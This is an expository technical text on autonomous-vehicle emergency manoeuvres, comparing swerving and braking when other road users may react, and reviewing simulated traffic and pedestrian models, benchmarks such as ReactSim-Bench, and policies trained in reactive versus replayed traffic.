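In the third case, traffic keeps to the right. An oncoming car has drifted over the centre line and is heading straight for the ego vehicle, 0.9 seconds from impact. The ego vehicle must be 1.9 metres to one side of it to get past. It swerves left, towards the lane the oncoming car came from, and moves 2.0 metres in those 0.9 seconds. If the oncoming car holds its course, the two pass 0.1 metres apart.

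Now suppose the other driver looks up and steers back towards the proper lane after 0.4 seconds. With a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², the limit Johnson and colleagues assumed for an oncoming driver turning back, the other car moves 0.5 metres sideways in the remaining half-second. It moves in the same direction as the ego vehicle, so only 1.5 metres separate their centre lines, and the cars hit with an overlap of 0.4 metres.

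The same correction helps a swerve to the right. A kerb might leave the ego vehicle only 1.5 metres of room on that side.

| Ego vehicle's manoeuvre | Oncoming car holds its course | Oncoming car steers back after 0.4 s |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve 2.0 m left | Misses by 0.1 m | Crash with 0.4 m overlap |
| Swerve 1.5 m right | Crash with 0.4 m overlap | Misses by 0.1 m |

Braking by the oncoming driver is easier to judge, because it lowers the impact speed whichever way the ego vehicle goes. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes a simulated head-on crash in which a wrong-way driver hits a stationary Waymo car at 29 mph. Waymo assumed the driver would not have reacted, because the circumstances suggested severe impairment or fatigue. If the driver had braked at 7 m/s² for the last second before impact, the impact speed would have been about 13 mph.

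Human drivers in a similar position respond in different ways. Johnson and colleagues describe a simulator study by Li, Rakotonirainy and Yan (2019) in which an oncoming car crossed the participant's lane from left to right. Of the participants, 51% only braked, 33% braked and steered left behind the car, and 16% braked and steered right. All those who steered left avoided a crash, but the oncoming car was programmed and never turned back. The drivers who steered left began to steer after 3.38 seconds on average, compared with 1.41 seconds for those who steered right. A driver who waits has more time to see where the other car is going but less time to move.

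Johnson and colleagues suggest that an early swerve towards the outside of the lane could also signal an intention to go that way and encourage the oncoming driver to turn back, but they did not test this.

Pedestrians who try to pass each other in a corridor sometimes step to the same side, then both step back, and repeat this several times. In *The Colliding Reciprocal Dance Problem*, Johnson (2019) calls this a reciprocal dance. It is usually harmless on foot, but vehicles cannot change direction so quickly and may collide. According to Johnson, robots will not collide if each one always has a way to stop without entering any space the others might need to stop. But robots that misjudge each other can keep triggering emergency stops, and if they also underestimate the space they need, the dance can end in a crash.

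In his demonstration, a person held a simulated car at full throttle towards a stationary cyclist while a collision-avoidance system repeatedly braked. The car's speed rose and fell until it hit the cyclist. The car stopped before reaching the cyclist when the system assumed weaker brakes or tightened the car's limits as it got closer. Because the system was counteracting its own driver and the cyclist never moved, the result shows how repeated corrections can fail, but it doesn't measure how often two drivers swerve into each other on real roads.

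### Cars further back

A driver's reaction can prevent one collision but put the driver behind at risk. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales et al., 2025) simulates a motorway where traffic averages 130 km/h and one car suddenly brakes at 9 m/s². In the model, the driver behind takes 2.5 seconds to respond, or 0.75 seconds with a warning system, plus up to 0.1 seconds for the sensors to detect the braking. The next driver cannot see past the car in front and starts to respond only when that car brakes, so the delays add up. At 130 km/h, the third car in line travels about 180 metres before it brakes if neither follower has a warning system, and about 60 metres if both do.

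The model also assumes that the first follower brakes only as hard as necessary to stop just short of the car ahead. This gives the car behind more room to stop, which makes up for part of its delay. Radio messages between vehicles would remove some of the delay, because the third driver could get a warning directly from the first car. But both cars need the equipment, and Lucas-Estañ and colleagues found that radio messages prevented more collisions than sensors only once over 20% of vehicles had it. The 2.5-second delay is much longer than the one second drivers took in Lechner and Malaterre's experiment, so the pile-ups in the model may be worse than those attentive drivers would have.

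A follower who swerves round the ego vehicle can avoid a crash but cause a much harder one behind it. In the first case, suppose that the follower starts to swerve after 1.0 second and clears the lane 0.9 seconds later, just in time. A third car is 15 metres behind the follower at the same speed. If its driver sees the stationary ego vehicle only once the lane is clear, and brakes at 7 m/s² one second after that, the third car hits the ego vehicle at about 12 m/s. If the follower had instead braked after 1.0 second and hit the ego vehicle, and the third driver had braked one second after the follower did, the third car would have hit the follower's car at about 5 m/s.

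Swerving into the oncoming lane carries a similar risk. In the third case, suppose that all the cars are travelling at 15 m/s and a second oncoming car is 30 metres behind the first. The second car reaches the ego vehicle one second after the first would have, so the ego vehicle has one second to get back into its own lane, or slightly longer if the second driver brakes. Getting back is also hard, and two of the three Leeds participants who escaped in the medium variant ran off the road while trying.

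### Comparing manoeuvres when a reaction is uncertain

To compare manoeuvres, let π stand for a policy, such as braking or swerving left. Let J₀(π) be the expected harm if the other road user does not react, J₁(π) the expected harm if they do, and q the probability that they react. Averaging over the two possibilities gives

J(π) = (1 − q)·J₀(π) + q·J₁(π)

A planner that relies on the non-reactive assumption in its strict form, in which the other road user simply carries on, minimises J₀ alone, which is the same as setting q to zero. The effect of doing this is easier to see if G(π) = J₀(π) − J₁(π) stands for the harm that a reaction removes:

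J(π) = J₀(π) − q·G(π)

G is negative when a reaction makes matters worse. If G is the same for every policy, leaving it out shifts all the scores equally and the best policy stays the best. Otherwise the planner can choose wrongly. Suppose that it prefers policy A to policy B because J₀(A) is lower. B is actually better when

q·(G(B) − G(A)) > J₀(B) − J₀(A)

In the head-on case, suppose a crash causes harm H whichever way the ego vehicle swerves, and let q be the probability that the other driver steers back. The expected harm is then q·H for a left swerve and (1 − q)·H for a right swerve. The planner always swerves left, but swerving right is better if q is greater than 1/2.

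The planner overestimates the danger of going right and underestimates the danger of going left. But it can also choose wrongly without underestimating any danger. Suppose the ego vehicle in the first case can either brake, with the follower behind it, or steer into a parked car at 10 m/s. If all the cars have equal mass and harm is measured by the square of the impact speed, steering causes a harm of 100 whether or not the follower reacts. Braking causes a harm of 15² = 225 if the follower does not react and 5.3² ≈ 28 if it brakes after 1.0 second.

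The strict assumption never makes either option look safer than it is. Under it, the planner compares a harm of 225 for braking with 100 for steering, and steers into the parked car. But braking has the lower expected harm whenever q is above 125/197 (about 0.63). If q were 0.78, the share of drivers in the American crash-recorder data who braked before a rear-end impact, the expected harm would be about 71 for braking and 100 for steering. The planner would choose the more harmful option because it overestimated the harm of braking but not of steering. An assumption that never underestimates the harm of any policy can therefore still rank policies wrongly.

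In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) compared manoeuvres in 1,880 simulations of a T-junction, varying the ego vehicle's speed, the time to collision and the road's friction. Steering strategies avoided 81% of collisions and cut the average remaining impact speed from 18.9 km/h with emergency braking alone to 9.0 km/h. Researchers would also need to vary how the other road user reacts to know whether steering would keep this advantage on a real road, because a reaction might help one manoeuvre more than the other.

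Two possible outcomes are usually too few. The crossing driver might brake in time, brake too late or speed up, and each reaction has its own probability q_k and harm J_k(π). The formula then becomes J(π) = Σ q_k·J_k(π), where k runs over the possible reactions and the probabilities add up to one.

The probabilities may also depend on the policy. In the head-on case, q was the same for both swerves, so a planner could rank them correctly with a forecast that gave some probability to the other car turning back. Such a forecast is uncertain but still non-reactive in the broader sense, because it does not depend on what the ego vehicle does. In the first case, by contrast, the following driver brakes because the ego vehicle does, and would have no reason to brake if the ego vehicle swerved out of the way. The planner therefore has to predict the driver's response to each manoeuvre, using a separate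 probability q(π) for each.

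## Models of other road users that react in simulation

Reactive agents are simulated road users whose motion responds to the ego vehicle. They offer one way to forecast how another road user will respond to each manoeuvre. They range from a formula for following the car ahead to neural networks that move every vehicle in a scene. Most were designed for ordinary traffic, so a model that produces convincing traffic may still respond unrealistically in the last two seconds before a crash.

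### Following the car ahead

The standard choice is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced it to reproduce jams on German motorways, with all the cars in a single lane. Its inputs are the car's speed v, its desired speed v₀, the gap g to the vehicle ahead and the speed Δv at which that gap is closing. Its output is an acceleration:

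a = a_max · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/g)²]

s* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2√(a_max·b))

Here s* is the desired gap, which combines a minimum gap s₀, the distance covered in a time headway T and an allowance for closing speed. The constants a_max and b are the greatest acceleration and a comfortable braking rate. On an empty road, the car accelerates to v₀. As the gap shrinks, the last term grows and the car brakes.

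In their AETHER simulator, Li and colleagues use a minimum gap of 2.5 metres, a headway of 1.2 seconds, an a_max of 2 m/s² and a b of 3 m/s². Take the earlier example in which the ego vehicle brakes from 15 m/s at 8 m/s², with another car 15 metres behind at the same speed. If 15 m/s is also the follower's desired speed, its desired gap at that moment is 2.5 + 15 × 1.2 = 20.5 metres, and

a = 2 × [1 − 1 − (20.5/15)²] = −3.7 m/s²

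The IDM follower brakes at 3.7 m/s² before the ego vehicle has lost any speed, because it is too close. Its braking rises to about 5.7 m/s² as the ego vehicle comes to rest, and the follower stops without a crash. A human driver who takes one second to respond and then brakes harder, at 7 m/s², hits the ego vehicle at 5.3 m/s. The model has no response time, so IDM traffic can make abrupt braking look safer than it is. The simulated driver of Schumann and colleagues has a response delay.

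A car controlled by IDM responds only to what is ahead in its own lane. In AETHER, another vehicle counts as ahead once its centre is within about two metres of the IDM car's path. If the ego vehicle approaches from a side road, its nose has reached roughly the middle of the lane by then. Until that moment, the IDM car keeps its speed, as it would under the non-reactive assumption.

IDM also never steers, so an oncoming IDM car cannot turn back into its own lane, which was the reaction that turned a near miss into a crash in the earlier head-on example. If two cars 27 metres apart are heading straight for each other at 15 m/s each, IDM's only response is to brake at about 35 m/s², more than three times what tyres can deliver.

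These limits also appear at ordinary junctions. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the IDM cars in the nuPlan benchmark with learned ones. In one junction scene, an IDM car followed the centre of its lane into the ego vehicle's path, while the learned car adjusted its turn to leave room. Across eight-second simulations of difficult scenes, 2.3% of outcomes with IDM traffic were collisions with the ego vehicle, against 1.5% with replayed traffic. However, IDM cars never left the road, and they need no training data and very little computing.

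### Replaying the recording until something is in the way

Some simulators replay recorded movements for as long as they make sense. In AETHER, each recorded car follows its original path and speed until the ego vehicle or another car blocks it. IDM then takes over the braking, and the car later catches up with its recorded schedule. Recorded cars that are on schedule ignore each other, because IDM would force them further apart than the real drivers were. The cars never change lanes, and Li and colleagues have not compared AETHER's traffic with real driving.

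*LitSim* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) intervenes earlier. A neural network forecasts where the vehicles near the ego vehicle will be over the next few seconds. If two of them would overlap, a learned policy takes control of the car that should give way, steers and brakes it until the conflict has passed, then lets it follow the recording again.

In 25-second simulations of American roads, the policy had to take over only 2.4% of the vehicles, and 3.5% of all vehicles collided, compared with 8.7% when IDM drove the traffic. Xin and colleagues attribute IDM's higher collision rate to its short following distances, which sometimes left too little room even for emergency braking. IDM avoided the crash in the worked example above, so its safety depends heavily on the chosen headway as well as on the formula.

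This approach depends on forecasting the conflict. Xin and colleagues report that their network sometimes misses conflicts, and that it has no record of a vehicle's past movements when the vehicle suddenly enters the area around the ego vehicle. This happens when a car pulls out from behind a parked truck, for example, so the forecast is least reliable in the situations where an emergency is most likely to begin.

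### Pedestrians pushed by forces

Pedestrians have no lane to follow, so they need a different kind of model. Helbing and Molnár's *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics* treats a walking person as if forces were acting on them. One force pulls the person towards their desired speed and direction, others keep them away from walls and other people, and another draws them towards things that interest them. The sum of the forces is the person's acceleration.

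The first force is (u − w)/τ, where u is the desired velocity, w is the current velocity and τ is the adjustment time. Li and colleagues use a τ of 0.5 seconds in their version. Someone who is standing still and wants to walk at 1.3 m/s therefore starts accelerating at 2.6 m/s² and reaches 63% of the desired speed after half a second.

Simulated crowds built this way spontaneously form patterns seen in real crowds. A road crossing is harder to reproduce, because a person at the kerb has to choose whether to go now or wait, and a sum of smooth forces does not include that decision. The theory also relies on habit. *Self-Organization Phenomena in Pedestrian Crowds* explains that people can respond almost automatically because they are used to the situations they normally meet, but few people are used to a car heading towards them at 50 km/h from 20 metres away.

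### Stepping off the kerb

AETHER's pedestrian model treats the decision to cross as a random event whose rate depends on the traffic. Epidemiologists use the same idea, called a hazard rate, for the chance of falling ill in the next moment. If the rate is λ, the chance of stepping into the road within a short time Δt is

P = 1 − exp(−λ·Δt)

and the rate itself follows

log λ = β₀ + β_g·g + β_y·y + β_w·t_w + β_c·c + β_d·d + β_v·v

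Here g is the time until the nearest approaching vehicle arrives, y is 1 if that vehicle is yielding and 0 otherwise, and t_w is how long the person has waited. The remaining inputs are whether there is a marked crossing (c), the distance to the kerb (d) and the walking speed (v). Li and colleagues fitted most of the coefficients to 7,147 moments from recordings made by cars, 1,138 of which ended with someone entering the road.

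Suppose a person is standing at the kerb, away from any marked crossing, and the nearest car is four seconds away. The fitted coefficients give about a 24% chance that the person steps out within a second. The chance rises to 50% if the person has already waited ten seconds, and is 87% if the person has only just arrived and the car is yielding.

Li and colleagues could not reliably estimate the effect of yielding from the recordings, because a car yielded in only 1.2% of the moments. They therefore chose a coefficient of 2, which multiplies the rate by about seven. The simulated pedestrian's strongest response to the ego vehicle is thus partly an assumption.

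Once the pedestrian is in the road, fixed rules replace the hazard rate. The program compares the car's arrival time with the time the person needs to get clear. If the car will arrive too soon, a person close to the kerb goes back. Someone further out runs if running will get them clear, and otherwise stops short of the car's path. The pedestrian's information about vehicles is 0.6 seconds old, which serves as a response time.

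These rules can make the pedestrian's choice depend on how the ego vehicle brakes. A pedestrian walking at 1.3 m/s, well out into the road and two metres from the point where the paths cross, stops if the car is 1.5 seconds away but runs if it is 2.1 seconds away. Light braking that delays the car by 0.6 seconds could therefore make the pedestrian run across instead of stopping. Harder braking counts as yielding if the car would stop more than a metre short, and the pedestrian then walks on. A planner that tests its manoeuvres against this model would have to forecast a different response to each.

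### How the pedestrian models compare

Li and colleagues tested their pedestrian model against three simpler ones. One is scripted to start walking when the ego vehicle's time to collision (TTC) falls below four seconds. The other two follow social forces, and one of them adds a rule for avoiding collisions. In each test, the ego vehicle held its speed, braked early, braked late or accelerated.

| Pedestrian model | Collided with the ego vehicle | Responded to what the ego vehicle did | Crossed earlier when the ego vehicle yielded |
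|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted trigger | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Social force | 22.5% | 20% | 0% |
| Social force with collision avoidance | 10% | 45% | 17% |
| AETHER | 0.8% | 100% | 92% |

The scripted pedestrian also set off when the ego vehicle was on a parallel road and would never have come near. The 92% is less impressive because Li and colleagues chose the yielding coefficient that produces it. A low collision rate also doesn't prove realism, because real pedestrians get hit. Better evidence comes from the model's predictions of when people in unseen recordings would step out, which had less than half the error of predictions that assumed a constant rate (0.13 against 0.30 on a logarithmic score).

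The choice between AETHER's pedestrians and scripted ones may matter less for ranking driving systems. Li and colleagues timed crossings so that a pedestrian entered the ego vehicle's lane 0.5 to 6 seconds before the vehicle arrived. In these crossings, four planners hit 20% of AETHER's pedestrians and 16% of scripted ones.

The model is least reliable in emergencies. No one stepped out in any of the 92 recorded moments when a car was less than two seconds away, so the program does not allow simulated pedestrians to do so unless the car is yielding. This rule excludes events such as a child running out from behind a parked car when the ego vehicle is one second away. A designer can get around the rule by making the simulated pedestrian inattentive, so that they check traffic only occasionally and may step out based on outdated information.

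The limits on movement have a similar effect. AETHER caps a pedestrian's acceleration at 1 m/s², which suits ordinary starts. At that limit, a pedestrian who notices a car half a second before it arrives can shift their position by only about 12 centimetres. In the earlier example, which allowed instant changes of speed, the possible positions spread over 2.2 metres. Real people under threat probably fall between the two, and a planner that assumes the 12-centimetre limit will pass much too close.

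AETHER models cyclists and motorcyclists with the same kind of hazard rate, and they can yield, stop or brake. The recordings contained too few of their decisions to fit any coefficients, so Li and colleagues chose all the coefficients themselves.

### Predicting the next movement

Neural networks can learn from recordings how vehicles respond, without hand-written rules. One family of these networks works like language models, which predict the next word from the words so far. *SMART* (2024) divides movement into short standard pieces and predicts each road user's next piece from the map and everyone's past movements.

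Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) use SMART as one of several kinds of traffic for testing planners in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*. In their version, each piece of motion lasts 0.5 seconds. The network picks a piece for every vehicle at once, the simulator carries them all out, and the network then predicts again from the new positions. If the ego vehicle has braked, the next prediction takes the braking into account.

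Simulated road users cannot respond between predictions. At 15 m/s, a car covers 7.5 metres in half a second, so whether the car behind stops in time can depend on when the ego vehicle brakes within that interval. This delay comes from the software and is unrelated to human response times.

SMART computes a step in less than 10 milliseconds on average, fast enough for interactive simulation. It won a 2024 Waymo contest for simulating realistic traffic. Enlarging the network from 7 million to 101 million parameters raised its realism score only from 0.759 to 0.761.

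SMART learns by imitation, so its cars do what recorded drivers did in similar situations. This works while the simulated situation resembles the recordings, but small errors can move the cars into situations unlike any in the data, and the model must then make its next prediction from there.

### Removing noise from future paths

Diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, can also generate traffic. During training, a program adds random noise to recorded paths, and a neural network learns to remove it. To create new traffic, the network starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by the map and past movements, until plausible paths for all the vehicles remain.

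A simple diffusion model generates several seconds of varied traffic movement at once, and the vehicles then follow it without reacting to the ego vehicle. When Peng, Yao and colleagues tested such a model, its collision rate with the ego vehicle was 8.9%, compared with 1.5% for plain replay.

Their own agents avoid this by giving each vehicle its own noise level at each future moment. The past is almost free of noise, and the distant future is mostly noise. As the simulation advances, the program replaces the ego vehicle's forecast with its actual motion and removes noise from the rest to match. Updating ten times a second brought the collision rate with the ego vehicle down to 1.45%. Times to collision in this traffic also matched real driving much more closely than IDM's did.

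A formula scores each vehicle by its distance from the ego vehicle, its relative speed and the angle between their headings. Only the highest-scoring vehicles react, and the rest replay their recorded motion. If an emergency swerve takes the ego vehicle towards a car with a low score, that car will continue as recorded until the scores change.

### Traffic that learns by driving against itself

In self-play, copies of one learning policy drive all the vehicles. Because they learn by trial and error, they can learn from conflicts that no recording contains. The method needs a great many simulated kilometres. Distelzweig and colleagues use the simulator PufferDrive, which runs about 9,000 times as many steps per second as nuPlan.

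Each of their agents receives its own state, the 31 nearest road users and 128 pieces of road, and returns a combination of acceleration and steering, so unlike an IDM car it can swerve. The reward has ten adjustable weights. The program draws them at random for each car in every training run and also gives them to the network as an input, so one network learns a range of driving styles. For testing, the researchers fix the weights to produce aggressive, normal or cautious traffic, or mix all three in one scene.

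Simulating different driving styles can test whether a manoeuvre still works if the other driver is less cooperative, which a single traffic model cannot show. But the styles come from reward settings rather than measurements of people. "Aggressive" describes a set of weights, and nobody has established what share of real drivers behaves that way or how fast such a driver responds to a car that swerves towards them. The agents also train against copies of themselves, so they may learn to rely on reactions that human drivers would not show.

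### A person at the wheel

A person can also drive the other vehicle. In *CommonRoad-Game*, Bi and Wang (2026) let someone with a steering wheel and pedals drive on a simulated road with a car controlled by a motion planner. When the person cuts in, hesitates or brakes late, the planner has to respond, which the programmed cars in most driving experiments cannot do.

The set-up avoids having to model human reactions but has other limitations. It runs no faster than real time, and like other simulator experiments it involves no danger and leads people to expect emergencies. Bi and Wang's software also gives the planner a forecast in which the human-driven car keeps its speed and steering angle, so the forecast leaves out the person's reactions to the planner.

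The software saves each session as a scenario for later tests. Once another planner meets that recording, the test has become log replay again.

### Why ordinary driving is poor practice for emergencies

*Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) points out that most learned traffic models train on datasets that seldom contain accidents, which limits how well they can produce dangerous situations. An imitation learner trained on thousands of cars that keep their distance, and almost none that brake at the limit, has little basis for predicting braking at the limit.

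Designers sometimes add the missing events by hand. *DriveZero* (2026) trains a driving policy in simulated traffic where 3% of the cars directly ahead of the ego vehicle may brake without warning. The simulation runs at five steps a second, and each of these cars has a 5% chance of starting to brake at each step, so it brakes after four seconds on average. It then slows at up to 10 m/s² until it stops. The policy can practice responding to emergencies this way, but the simulation does not show how the car ahead would behave if the ego vehicle caused the emergency.

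Other models learn directly from crashes. Peng, Guo and colleagues built a crash generator that reproduces the sequence of danger, response and braking in real collisions, and they compared its response times and braking severity with those in the crash records. This approach addresses the shortage of examples more directly than adding random braking does, but the crash records, like the recorder data, leave out drivers who avoided a collision.

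Until recently, the usual tests of learned traffic models could not reveal such weaknesses. The Waymo contest that SMART won scores how closely simulated scenes resemble recorded ones, and lets the traffic model drive the ego vehicle as well. A model that controls both cars in a conflict can move them so that they don't collide. In a real test, the policy being tested drives the ego vehicle, and the traffic model has to respond to whatever that policy does.

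### Testing whether simulated traffic reacts

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built *ReactSim-Bench*, a test in which the ego vehicle departs from the recording. They started from nuPlan scenes where other cars were close, and ran a planning program 16 times on each to propose different routes for the ego vehicle. They filtered out routes that stayed too near the original, left the road or involved no conflict, then checked the rest by hand, partly to ensure that the other cars could avoid a crash by driving reasonably.

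The final set has 2,636 scenes. In 937 of them, the ego vehicle keeps its path but changes its speed, in 900 it moves sideways within or between lanes, and in 799 it goes in another direction. Each scene has one second of history followed by eight seconds of simulation. The traffic model controls up to 63 nearby road users, while the ego vehicle follows its new route without reacting to them.

Recorded traffic, which cannot react when replayed, collided with the ego vehicle at least once in 83% of scenes, and the time to collision fell below half a second in 98%. The traffic therefore has to react to avoid a crash.

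Zhang and colleagues count the cars that hit the ego vehicle and were at fault under the benchmark's rules. A car is not at fault if it was standing still or the ego vehicle hit it from behind. They also count cars that come within half a second of a collision, crashes between other road users, vehicles that leave the road or drive the wrong way, and impossible acceleration or steering.

The table gives the average number of at-fault collisions with the ego vehicle per scene, first with the ego vehicle on its new route and then with the traffic model driving every vehicle. The last column shows how far the simulated paths strayed from the recorded ones when the model drove every vehicle.

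| Traffic model | Method | Collisions, ego vehicle on a new route | Collisions, model drives everyone | Distance from the recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Recorded paths | 0.983 | – | – |
| CTG | Diffusion | 0.620 | 0.253 | 1.94 m |
| VBD | Diffusion | 0.228 | 0.082 | 1.16 m |
| MTR | Direct path prediction | 0.146 | 0.078 | 2.55 m |
| CATK | Next movement | 0.143 | 0.010 | 0.80 m |
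| SMART | Next movement | 0.142 | 0.013 | 0.80 m |
| TrajTok | Next movement | 0.141 | 0.010 | 0.83 m |

The best models removed about 86% of the collisions that replay caused, so learned traffic does react to some extent. But one at-fault collision in seven scenes is a high rate for conflicts that people had confirmed were avoidable. The three next-movement models had 11 to 15 times as many collisions as they did when they also drove the ego vehicle.

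How closely a model matched the recording was a poor guide to how well it reacted. MTR strayed further from the recorded paths than CTG but had less than a quarter as many collisions. CATK, a version of SMART with extra training, had better realism scores than SMART but reacted slightly worse. In one scene, the ego vehicle joined a main road from a ramp earlier than it had in the recording. The car behind slowed in time when TrajTok controlled it. It hit the ego vehicle when controlled by CATK, which slowed it too little, and by CTG, which kept it close to its recorded speed.

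Predicting more often generally helped, because the traffic model could take the ego vehicle's actions into account sooner. The results in the table come from two predictions per second. Predicting even more often did not help every model, since each new prediction can add errors.

The test has limited value for studying emergencies because Zhang and colleagues mark any acceleration or braking above 6 m/s² as impossible, although a car on dry asphalt can brake at nearly 10 m/s². SMART exceeded this limit in 9.7% of its steps and TrajTok in 3.2%. Some of those steps may be unrealistic jerks and others emergency stops, but the score treats them alike. A traffic model tuned to this score could learn to brake more gently than a driver would in an emergency.

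The comparison also includes neither IDM nor human drivers, so it cannot show whether cars controlled by learned models react better than IDM's simple formula, or how many of the remaining crashes a human driver would have avoided.

### Pedestrians still replay their recordings

Reactive simulation has advanced mostly for cars. In nuPlan, Karnchanachari and colleagues made pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded paths, and several later benchmarks have done the same. Distelzweig and colleagues offer traffic in many driving styles, but their pedestrians and cyclists also repeat recorded paths. Li and colleagues replay the recorded pedestrians when they compare driving systems in AETHER, and use their reactive pedestrians in separate crossing tests.

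ReactSim-Bench simulates pedestrians and cyclists, but its measures of collisions and near misses with the ego vehicle count only other vehicles. A traffic model could therefore make every pedestrian walk into the side of the ego vehicle without lowering its score on either measure.

This gap matters more for an evasive manoeuvre than for ordinary driving. If the Santa Monica crash were replayed with the next lane empty, a policy could get a perfect score by steering behind the girl every time, without ever being tested on a child who stops or turns back.

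## What a policy learns when others never react, or always do

In 2019 Porav and Newman trained a collision-mitigation policy that could steer as well as brake. They assumed that other road users "cannot themselves actively avoid the collision by braking or changing direction". Later researchers trained policies in traffic that never reacts, in traffic that gives way, and in mixtures of the two, then tested some of them in a different kind of traffic. Policies trained among drivers who give way often crashed when other drivers behaved differently. But nearly all of this later work concerns ordinary driving, so it is weak evidence about the last second before a crash.

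### Steering around people on fixed paths

Porav and Newman's policy receives a small camera image in which every pixel is already labeled as, for example, road, vehicle or pedestrian. One neural network compresses the image to 128 numbers. A second predicts what those numbers will be a moment later, given the ego vehicle's current steering and braking. A third uses the present and predicted numbers to choose how to steer and brake. The first two learned from recordings of the autopilot in the CARLA simulator, with random noise added to its controls. The third learned by trial and error in simulated emergencies. Because the second network's input includes the ego vehicle's action, it could in principle learn how other road users respond to that action, but none of them responded in the emergencies used to train the policy.

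Each emergency started with a random time to collision (TTC) between 0.25 and 1.5 seconds, a random car speed between 1 and 30 m/s, and a random pedestrian speed between 1 and 5 m/s. Up to ten other cars and ten other pedestrians were nearby. In about half the scenarios, the program put a pedestrian on a path that would meet the car if the car kept its speed. In about half, it did the same with another vehicle.

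The researchers trained two versions of the policy with different rewards:

R_count = −(n_ped + n_occ)

R_injury = −(n_ped·P_ped + n_occ·P_occ)

Here n_ped and n_occ are the numbers of pedestrians and car occupants in the crash, and P_ped and P_occ are their risks from the injury curves given earlier. The count is the flat penalty described earlier, so it doesn't depend on impact speed. The injury reward does depend on speed, and it penalizes hitting a car much less than hitting a pedestrian. One pedestrian struck at 50 km/h adds the same penalty as about 17 car occupants who each undergo a delta-v of 30 km/h.

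Porav and Newman compared both versions with a car that only braked in a straight line. The table shows the average risk to pedestrians as a percentage.

| TTC | Speed | Straight-line braking | Policy trained on the count | Policy trained on injury risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 10 m/s | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 s | 20 m/s | 5.40 | 2.46 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 s | 30 m/s | 6.08 | 2.86 | 3.49 |
| 0.75 s | 10 m/s | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |
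| 0.75 s | 20 m/s | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 s | 30 m/s | 1.65 | 1.80 | 1.63 |
| 1.0 s | 10 m/s | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 s | 20 m/s | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 s | 30 m/s | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |

At a TTC of 1.5 seconds, the risk was zero for all three, as the stopping-distance arithmetic would suggest. Steering helped most at TTCs below one second. For car occupants, the policy trained on injury risk matched or beat braking at every speed and TTC reported. At 20 m/s, the policy trained on the count did worse than braking at each TTC up to one second (for example, 0.75% against 0.60% at 0.75 seconds), possibly because a mild crash adds as much to the count as a severe one.

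The differences between the policies are more informative than the percentages. A car that brakes at 9.8 m/s² from 30 m/s is still travelling at 89 km/h after 15 metres, and a pedestrian's risk at that speed is about 75% on the injury curve. The average of 6% therefore probably includes many runs in which the car hit no pedestrian. The policy took about 100 milliseconds per decision on an ordinary processor, a fifth of the time available at a TTC of 0.5 seconds.

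Porav and Newman tested the policies and the baseline only on road users who never react, so the results cannot show whether steering would keep its advantage if people did. If a pedestrian always keeps moving, the car can safely steer behind her. Braking also works better, because it gives her more time to get clear. Full braking from 20 m/s at a TTC of 0.75 seconds delays the car's arrival by about 0.24 seconds. In that time someone running at 5 m/s covers another 1.2 metres, which may be enough. If she stops, both benefits disappear, and we can't tell from this experiment whether steering or braking would lose more of its effectiveness.

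The assumption that others do not react may do less harm when very little time remains before impact. Someone who first notices the danger 0.75 seconds before impact and needs a second to respond will not change course in time. But a pedestrian may have seen the car before its sensors detected her, and could already be slowing down or turning back when the policy starts to steer.

### Swapping the traffic between training and testing

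The clearest evidence on how other cars' reactions affect what a policy learns comes from Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings of city driving. In *Waymax*, Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023) trained one group of policies in replayed traffic, which doesn't react, and another among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The IDM cars kept to their recorded paths but adjusted their speed to avoid whatever was ahead. Each group was then tested in both kinds of traffic.

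In each test, the policy controlled one car for eight seconds. The reward subtracted a point for colliding and a point for leaving the road, and gave nothing for making progress. The collision figures below are averages over three training runs.

| Traffic in training | Traffic in testing | Scenes with a collision | Progress along the route (recorded driver = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Replay | 8.67% | 194% |
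| Replay | IDM | 4.91% | 215% |
| IDM | Replay | 25.15% | 163% |
| IDM | IDM | 6.50% | 178% |

Policies trained among IDM cars collided almost four times as often when tested in traffic that did not react. Policies trained on replay had fewer collisions in both kinds of traffic, including the IDM traffic the other policies were trained in. Fu and colleagues believe that the IDM-trained policies overfit to cars that stop for them, or exploit those cars. If the other car brakes whenever a crash is likely, training gives the policy little incentive to avoid crashes.

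A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose that pulling out in front of another car saves time worth b, a crash costs c, and the other driver gives way with probability y. Pulling out is worth

b − (1 − y)·c

on average, so it pays when y is greater than 1 − b/c. If the time saved is worth a twentieth of a crash, the threshold is 0.95. An IDM car with room to brake always gives way, so y is 1 and the policy learns to pull out. A replayed car never does, so y is 0 and the policy learns to wait.

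Always waiting and always pulling out can both be wrong among real drivers. If 90% of them give way, a policy that always pulls out loses 0.05c each time on average. If 99% do, a policy that always waits gives up 0.04c. In Waymax the policy got no reward for saving time, so b was zero. IDM traffic therefore didn't reward pulling out, but it removed much of the penalty for doing so carelessly.

The result favours training with unreactive traffic even if most real drivers react. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 78% of encounters go as they would with an IDM car and 22% as they would with a replayed one. The replay-trained policies would then collide in about 5.7% of scenes and the IDM-trained ones in about 10.6%. The replay-trained policies would do better under any other mixture too, because they did better at both extremes. But real reactions are not a mixture of these extremes. For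 example, an IDM car never swerves, so this test includes no driver who steers into the space the ego vehicle has chosen.

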